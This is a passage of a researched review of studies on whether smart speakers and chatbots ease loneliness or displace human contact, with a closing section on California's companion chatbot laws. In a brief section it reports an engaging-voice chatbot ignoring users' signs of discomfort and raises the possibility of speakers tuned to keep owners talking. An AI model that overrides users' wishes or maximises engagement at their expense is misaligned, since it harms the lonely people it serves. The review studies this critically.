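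Earlier reviews had even less evidence to draw on. In *Voice-Activated Virtual Home Assistant Use and Social Isolation and Loneliness*, Corbett, Wright and colleagues (2021) found no usable studies through a database search, so they took the seven they reviewed from their own collections and from reference lists. Two of the seven analysed online reviews. Only the German study of 11 people measured loneliness numerically, by asking participants every three months how often they felt lonely. Corbett and colleagues conclude that the devices may help some people but say the research is in its infancy.

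Marziali, Franceschetti and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation of Older Adults Through Voice Assistants*, reviewed 16 articles, including two conference talks, a plan for a future study and the review by Corbett and colleagues. Most were about whether older people could use the technology or liked it, with loneliness as a minor theme. Only the 16-person study by Jones and colleagues reported scores on a loneliness scale before and after people used a voice assistant. Marziali and colleagues nevertheless describe the studies that directly addressed loneliness as positive and promising.

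Two reviews from 2025 reach similar conclusions from different kinds of evidence. *Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults* (Dino, Leinbach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 articles about smart speakers, most commonly with 11 to 20 participants. It reports that the devices were "consistently associated" with less loneliness and depression. But in Kim's matched comparison, people with a speaker did no better on depression than people without one. Eight of the 20 articles scored 100% for quality, but the criteria depend on the type of study, so an interview study can get full marks even though it can't show that a speaker reduced loneliness.

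Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, reviewed only nine studies, but six were randomised trials. Loneliness fell significantly in six of the nine. This is stronger causal evidence than Dino and colleagues had, but six of the studies used robots and only two used voice assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the three unsuccessful interventions were too short, since one lasted a single session and another a week. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and acknowledge that they can't say for certain why some interventions worked better than others.

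### The 2026 meta-analysis

The most detailed recent estimate for older people comes from Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*. They found 17 studies of people without cognitive impairment, in which 4 to 291 participants used a device (median 18). Nine studies used robots, four used voice assistants, two used on-screen characters and two used chatbots.

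Across the ten studies with usable scores, loneliness fell by an average of 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52), and it did not rise in any of them. Satake and colleagues had planned to compare people with and without a device, but too few studies allowed it. They used only the changes among device users, even when a study also had a control group, so their estimate corresponds to the 4-point fall in the earlier example, not to the 1-point benefit.

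None of the studies reported the correlation between people's scores before and after, so Satake and colleagues assumed it was 0.5. The choice matters because they divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, which is smaller when the correlation is higher. With the same raw scores, an effect of 0.35 would become about 0.30 at a correlation of 0.3 and about 0.45 at 0.7. They tried both values and describe the results as stable.

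The fall was 0.48 with robots (0.02 to 0.94) and 0.27 with the other devices (0.17 to 0.37). The 0.21 gap could easily be due to chance, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.67. The researchers hypothesize that a body, gaze and movement may make a device better company.

The meta-analysis gives no separate estimate for voice assistants. The interval for the non-robotic devices is so narrow that the six studies must have had about 400 participants in total, so they almost certainly include the South Korean study of 291 people. Three of the others used Amazon Echo devices and came from the same American research group, and two of those three probably had the same participants. The meta-analysis therefore adds little to what the individual studies already showed about voice assistants.

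Only one of the 17 studies used a large language model, and it did not report the averages needed for pooling. The pooled estimate therefore can't show the effects of newer conversational assistants. No study measured social isolation with a validated scale, so the results can't show whether people had more or less contact with others.

Satake and colleagues rated one study as high quality, ten as moderate and six as low. They write that the interventions differed too much to allow firm conclusions about cause. They did not rate the certainty of the evidence as a whole.

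### Results from randomised trials

*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials. Three of them measured loneliness, with 190 people in the analysis. The average effect favoured the devices by 0.67, which was larger than in the before-and-after analysis, but the interval ran from a 2.57 reduction in loneliness to a 1.23 increase. That range includes both large benefit and large harm, so the result doesn't show whether the devices reduce loneliness. Gou and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

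One of the three trials tested a robotic seal for people with dementia, and another tested a robot for care home residents. The third was apparently the 50-person study of Alexa routines by Shade and colleagues, in which everyone had a device. If so, none of the three trials compared a voice assistant with no device. Neither 2026 meta-analysis includes the Wisconsin trial of 269 people, which found no significant difference in loneliness.

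*Efficacy of relational agents for loneliness across age groups* (Sha, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) provides the best comparison of trials with other studies. It pools five randomised trials and nine uncontrolled studies of "relational agents", software designed to build relationships with users. The trials alone gave a somewhat smaller effect than all 14 studies together, and the interval for the trials just included zero. In the table, positive numbers mean less loneliness.

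| Analysis | Studies | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues, all studies | 14 | 0.55 (0.23 to 0.88) |
| Sha and colleagues, randomised trials only | 5 | 0.44 (−0.05 to 0.92) |
| Sha and colleagues, robots only | 8 | 0.77 (0.15 to 1.40) |
| Sha and colleagues, app-based agents only | 6 | 0.29 (−0.06 to 0.64) |
| Satake and colleagues, change before to after | 10 | 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) |
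| Gou and colleagues, randomised trials only | 3 | 0.67 (−1.23 to 2.57) |

The average of 0.55 is weak evidence about the effect of an Echo. Many of the robots were artificial pets that users could stroke, and only one of the studies of app-based agents looked at Alexa. Sha and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably lie. It ran from a reduction in loneliness of 1.52 to an increase of 0.42, so even a reliable average would be a poor basis for predicting the effect of one particular device.

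### Missing, small and repeated studies

Researchers may not publish studies that find no benefit, and journals may be less willing to accept them. Griffin and Powell acknowledge that this "file drawer problem" could have inflated the positive results in their review. The distortion is worst when studies are small. Suppose the true effect of a speaker is 0.2 and many teams run trials with 20 people in each group. A result in favour of the speaker must reach about 0.64 to be significant, which about one trial in ten would do. If journals published only those trials, every published effect would be more than three times the true one.

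In the analysis by Sha and colleagues, smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The researchers used a method called trim-and-fill, which estimates what unpublished studies might have found, adds those estimates and recalculates the average. This lowered the average effect from 0.55 to 0.20, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.51.

Sha and colleagues think this correction is too severe, because it assumes that the missing studies found increased loneliness, whereas failed interventions usually have no effect. But if a device has no effect, people who receive it will still end up lonelier than the control group in about half of small trials, by chance, so the missing studies could have found increased loneliness without any device doing harm. Their stronger objection is that trim-and-fill overcorrects when true effects differ between studies, as they seem to here. Sha and colleagues conclude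 that the average effect is probably small to moderate. Satake and colleagues found no significant sign of missing studies, but such tests often miss the problem when there are only ten studies.

Repeated samples distort counts of favourable papers more than they distort pooled averages. If the two Midwestern papers describe the same people, one of the 11 favourable papers in Griffin and Powell's review adds no independent evidence. In the pooled estimate for non-robotic devices, the duplicates would make up only about 4% of the participants. Some studies also appear in several reviews, so agreement between reviews is weaker confirmation than it appears. The 16-person study by Jones and colleagues, for example, is in at least four.

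### The case for larger trials

The reviewers make a reasonable case that these findings justify larger trials. Sha and colleagues point out that a device is always available to someone confined to bed, who may wait days for a visitor. They also expect that providing devices to many people will be cheap once the groundwork is done, and they suggest a regional or national pilot in which devices complement human contact. Griffin and Powell want longer studies that test for harm as well as benefit and identify who benefits most. Housing associations, for example, could then offer speakers to the residents most likely to benefit.

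Because the device is so cheap, even a small benefit might be worthwhile, and existing studies are too weak to rule one out. But a trial would need nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2, about four times as many as in the three trials that Gou and colleagues pooled. The pilot would also need a control group.

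## Whether conversational AI replaces contact with people

A three-week trial found that daily chats with a companion chatbot made no significant difference to people's loneliness or social lives, and a larger four-week trial found at most small differences between text and voice. People who talk to chatbots the most tend to be lonelier and to socialise less, but they chose how much to talk, so the loneliness may have come first. Nearly all of this evidence concerns chatbots on phones and computers, so it applies only partly to smart speakers.

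### The arguments for harm and for benefit

The simplest argument for harm is that people spend time with a device that they could have spent with other people. Whether they lose contact this way depends on what they would otherwise have done. A widower loses contact if he chats to Alexa instead of ringing his brother, but not if he would otherwise have watched a quiz show. A device could also reduce contact without taking up much time. Loneliness pushes people to look for company, so ten soothing minutes with a chatbot might leave them feeling no need to phone anyone.

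Another concern is dependence. Researchers distinguish emotional dependence (feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it) from problematic use (compulsive use that damages other parts of life). People might also get less practice with each other. A chatbot is patient and available at any hour, and users never owe it a favour, so friends may come to seem demanding by comparison. Any loss of social skills would be hard to detect in a short trial, because these skills probably take years to fade.

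The main argument that conversational assistants help people is that they can make users feel heard, which means sensing that someone has understood their thoughts and feelings and responded with attention and respect. Command-based assistants could rarely do this. Conversational assistants are also available at any hour, and a housebound person without visitors has little human contact for them to displace. They might even increase contact by suggesting a call to a friend or helping the person rehearse a difficult conversation.

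### Displacement by command-based speakers

There is very little evidence on whether command-based speakers displace human contact. None of the studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a validated measure of social isolation, and the Wisconsin trial measured social activity only as part of a broader score. Nearly all participants in Tang and colleagues' study said their sense of social connection had not changed, but people may not notice making one fewer call each week.

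An organisation can also decide to replace a user's contact with people, as when the Echo replaced staff phone calls in the Houston study. A care provider could do this to save money even if no user became attached to a speaker.

### Text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice

The most detailed evidence on voice comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 American adults to use OpenAI's ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and also to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. Both voices ran on the same software, but written instructions made the neutral voice reserved and professional and the engaging voice warm and expressive.

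Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the results can show whether voice is better or worse than text, but not whether either is better than no chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Both scores fell by about 0.02 points a week, less than a tenth of a point over the whole study, on scales three and five points wide. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain these changes.

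The table gives their main results at the end of the four weeks. The voice columns compare people who spent equal time with the chatbot. The last column gives the difference associated with about 2.7 more minutes of daily use, which is one standard deviation.

| Outcome (range of scale) | Neutral voice against text | Engaging voice against text | About 2.7 more minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
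| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that both voices were associated with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text, and that these advantages faded among people who used the chatbot longer. The differences are tiny. A fall of 0.04 in loneliness is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, as if one person in three had moved one step on one of the eight loneliness questions.

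The evidence for these differences is also weaker than the paper suggests. The published standard errors match a sample of 4,905, which is the 981 participants counted once for each of the five times they answered the questionnaires. This makes the results look more than twice as precise as they are. With a sample of 981, the p-values for loneliness would be about 0.20 for the neutral voice and 0.28 for the engaging one, instead of the published 0.005 and 0.02. The engaging voice's link with lower dependence would still be significant (p about 0.01). In a separate analysis of the weekly scores, which did account for repeated answers from the same person, neither voice differed significantly from text on any of the four outcomes.

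Comparing people who spent equal time with the chatbot causes another problem, because the voices affected how long people used it. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Matching people who spent six minutes a day would therefore compare text users who were keener than average with typical users of the engaging voice, which undoes part of the benefit of random assignment.

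When the groups are compared without matching on time, the engaging voice's advantage over text shrinks from 0.03 to about 0.01 points for loneliness and from 0.11 to about 0.04 points for dependence, according to a rough estimate from the published figures. Chance could easily produce differences of that size in a study of 981 people. So the randomized comparison gives no good reason to think that a voice makes people more or less lonely than text does, at least over four weeks of short conversations.

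The same doubts apply to the results for conversation topics. People who had to discuss personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier (by 0.03 points) and slightly less dependent (by 0.06) than those who chose their own. Neither difference would be significant if the analysis counted each person once.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%) completed the study. Some left, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row or sent very few messages. If people who disliked one version of the chatbot were more likely to leave, the groups would no longer have been comparable.

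### People who talked more

Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. They were also more dependent on it. These links would remain statistically significant with the correct sample size, but the researchers did not randomly assign how long each participant talked. If a participant's closest friend moved away in the second week, that might have made them both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

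In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that people who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (correlation −0.09), and that those who used it more tended to end up socialising less than before (−0.22). Such links can be confusing when taken together, because the least sociable people tended to become slightly more sociable. Phang and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as the reason.

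The correlation of −0.22 means that time with the chatbot accounts for about 5% of the variation in how much people's socialising changed. Even the heaviest user in the study averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the results can't show what happens to someone who talks to an assistant for several hours a day.

Fang and colleagues also asked participants at the end of the study whether they saw the chatbot as a friend. Those who did socialised less with people and were more dependent on the chatbot. This is the closest the study comes to showing that a chatbot seen as a friend replaces contact with people. But participants reported the friendship and their social lives at the same time, so people with fewer friends may have been more willing to consider the chatbot one.

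### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

People who choose to talk to ChatGPT may differ from people assigned to do so in a study, so Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary customers. Most of the paper's lead team worked at OpenAI. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature, and added them to the group they were following. They analysed about 6,000 of these heavy users over three months. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations, and software searched them for signs such as affection, loneliness or requests for support.

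Most heavy users showed few such signs. Most of the signs appeared in less than 1% of the typical user's conversations, if at all. They were common only in roughly the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this small group, where any dependence or displacement is most likely to occur.

Phang and colleagues fitted a trend line for each person who had used voice mode on at least 14 days, about half of the group. Most people's emotional talk stayed level or declined, while a small number of people's increased. The declines are hard to interpret because people entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use. If a bad day led someone to talk to ChatGPT for hours, later conversations would probably be calmer even if the person's attachment had not weakened. The increases are just as hard to interpret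 because the researchers had no information about events in users' lives.

A survey asked 4,076 users, including heavy users and a random sample of people who used voice mode, whether they considered ChatGPT a friend. Heavy users were slightly more likely to agree, but only a minority of either group did. Among about 400 respondents whose conversations software could also analyse, those who agreed expressed more affection and sought more support. This suggests that people's answers are related to how they use the chatbot. However, the respondents may not have been typical, because they volunteered through a pop-up on the website and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

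In the customer data, most signs of emotional talk were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which assigned voice use at random, there was no clear sign that voice made people talk more emotionally, and by some measures the text conversations were more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversation choose voice. The same may be true of smart speakers.

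### Trials with a comparison group

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either messaging Replika, a chatbot designed for companionship, or playing word games. Word games are a good comparison because they also involve language, a screen and a daily routine, but no companion.

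The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness or on social health, a measure that covers belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The trial is therefore evidence against a large benefit or harm, but it could easily have missed a small one.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that chatbot users who more strongly wanted company or support saw the chatbot as more human. Those who saw it as more human reported that it had affected their relationships more. The researchers propose that wanting connection leads people to anthropomorphize the chatbot, which in turn changes how they deal with other people. They describe this as a possible cause for concern.

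The finding is less worrying than it sounds because of how the researchers measured impact. Participants rated the chatbot's effect on their relationships from harmful to helpful, and the researchers used only how far each rating was from neutral. Someone who said that Replika had greatly improved her marriage would score the same as someone who said it had badly damaged hers. The ratings were also people's own judgements, and someone who sees the chatbot as almost human may be more inclined to think it has influenced her, whether or not it has.

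De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, report more favourable results. In a single-session experiment, chatting to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a seven-day experiment with a control condition, the companion consistently reduced loneliness over the week. People underestimated how much it would help.

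To find out why an AI companion relieved loneliness, De Freitas and colleagues compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simple chatbot that could only do a few tasks. Both the quality of the conversation and feeling heard helped to explain the relief, but feeling heard mattered more. The older Alexa was more like the simple chatbot, while an assistant such as Alexa+ could be much closer to the companion.

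The two sets of results need not conflict. De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to the companion, while the questionnaire in the Replika trial asks about a person's relationships more generally. Someone might feel better for an hour after a chat every evening and still have nobody to drive them to hospital. That relief is worth having, particularly on nights when no one else is available, but a week of it does not necessarily lead to a lasting fall in loneliness.

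Attachment to an AI may change faster than loneliness. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to type to one of four chatbots about social and emotional matters for at least 10 minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 people went on using AI and the internet as usual. The first group's average rating of attachment to the AI rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the second group's.

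Some of the increase may come from the instructions, which suggested, among other activities, trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. Participants who had tried this for weeks may have felt they ought to report some success. The first group also rated the chatbot they had been using, whereas the second rated AI in general, which is harder to feel attached to. Even so, the study makes it plausible that people can grow attached to a conversational assistant within weeks if they use it for personal conversation. By comparison, the Würzburg students' friendship scores for their command-based speakers rose only slightly in 11 weeks.

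### Following users for a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. It tested whether social use of chatbots predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later use. The results depended on the measure of loneliness.

An increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness when researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The two measures therefore support different claims, the first that chatbots make people lonelier and the second that lonely people turn to chatbots.

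Both claims could be true, and Folk and Dunn suggest that lonely people may seek company from chatbots and become lonelier over time as a result. The claim that chatbots make people lonelier is less certain, because if they were replacing friends, the broader measure of connection should have fallen too. Chatbot use may affect how isolated people feel before it affects their broader sense of connection, or the answers to one question may have been noisy. A slow event such as the end of a marriage could also increase chatbot use first and loneliness a few months later. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

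For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether chatbots displace contact with people. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The results were similar for all three measures of involvement: how far chatbots were part of daily life, how far people used them for company, and how much people confided in them.

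The links were weak. A person one standard deviation more involved in chatbots spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with wellbeing 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two, we find that displacement could explain a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing.

In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, less in-person contact explains roughly 30% of the link between greater involvement with chatbots and lower wellbeing, which doesn't support their statement that it "mainly explained" the link. After they accounted for time with people, greater involvement was still associated with wellbeing about 0.06 standard deviations lower. This remaining association was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it was more than twice as large as the part explained by reduced contact.

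A bigger problem for the displacement claim is that the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they could not see whether it had fallen. A student who left university and lost touch with her friends could have started using Character.AI more because her evenings were empty. The survey would record high involvement, little contact and low wellbeing, just as it would if using the chatbot had led her to see her friends less. Involvement at the start also predicted involvement a year later, but it had no significant direct link with later wellbeing.

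### From chatbots to household speakers

The people in these studies were much younger than most participants in the smart speaker trials, with an average age of about 40 in the study by Fang and colleagues and 34 in the Replika trial. An 85-year-old who lives alone may have fewer contacts for an assistant to displace, but each one may matter more. If her only regular conversation is a weekly call from her son, and he calls less because he knows she has Alexa+, she loses a great deal. Fang and colleagues found that older participants ended up slightly more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but they did not design the study to test this, and most of their participants were of working age.

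Several differences between a chatbot and a speaker could also change the effects:

- **Privacy.** Anyone in the room can hear a conversation with a speaker. Participants in the 28-day study disclosed more about themselves in text than in speech, perhaps because typing is more discreet. That would limit how much people confide in a speaker in a family kitchen, but it matters less to someone who lives alone.
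- **Memory.** An assistant that remembers last week's hospital appointment and asks about it may make its owner feel more heard. It may also be harder to give up. ChatGPT's memory was switched on in the 28-day study, but four weeks gave it little time to build up.
- **Starting the conversation.** Participants in the trials began the chats themselves, usually because it was their task for the day. Alexa+ can speak first, so it could interrupt an evening with visitors or break a long silence for someone who has none.
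- **Other uses.** Time spent with a speaker may be time on a call to another person, so total hours of use would be a poor measure of displacement.

Whether an assistant increases contact with people depends partly on what it says. Fang and colleagues used software to classify chatbots' replies. The text chatbot suggested a social activity in about 15% of its replies and mentioned the value of human relationships in about 23%. The voice chatbots did both less often. The chatbot with the engaging voice ignored signs that a user was uncomfortable or wanted space in about 14% of replies, compared with 3% for the text chatbot. The researchers suggest that this is more likely in spoken conversation because the chatbot may cut people off before they finish a thought. Such interruptions would particularly bother older people who speak slowly.

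These percentages come from a 2024 version of ChatGPT under special instructions, so they are weak evidence of how Alexa+ behaves now. But they show that the same underlying system can encourage human contact more or less often depending on how its makers set it up. A company could program a speaker to mention a neighbour's birthday, or to keep its owner talking. Keeping the owner talking would probably increase use, which a company can measure more easily than whether its customers have seen their friends.

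The finding most likely to carry over is that a small group accounts for most of the emotional use. A few of the Würzburg students probably accounted for most of the greetings, too. If a conversational speaker displaces human contact, it may do so for only one owner in twenty, and the average amount of contact would barely change. A trial with 50 people in each group would then include only two or three people affected this way.

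### Voice assistants under California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots and exempts some smart speakers, but newer assistants may not meet the conditions for exemption. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), the definition excludes a stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice-activated assistant if it "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" and does not produce responses "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user".

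The original Alexa fits the first condition well, since it carried over little from one request to the next. Whether it meets the second is less clear, because some older owners laughed at its morning greeting or found its company comforting, though legislators presumably had stronger reactions in mind. The first condition also concerns what the device does, not what its owner feels, so a user's one-sided friendship with a command-based speaker would probably not bring the speaker under the law.

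Alexa+ has a weaker claim to the exemption because it keeps the context of earlier conversations and can sound empathetic, which counts against it on both conditions. Without the exemption, it would be a companion chatbot only if it also met the main definition. That definition depends on whether a system is capable of meeting social needs, even if, as Amazon could argue, people use Alexa+ mostly to control lights and book tables. The law firm ZwillGen takes the exemptions to mean that any system with that capability is covered. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects continuing uncertainty about general-purpose assistants, partly because it is unclear when repeated interactions count as a sustained relationship.

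If the law applies to an assistant, its operator must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. The operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

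Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. It sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The bill's summary in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* lists changes to the section on operators' duties but none to the section containing the speaker exemption.

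Both laws mainly address suicide and child protection. SB 243's break reminders are for minors, so lonely older adults who talk to an assistant all day may not receive them.
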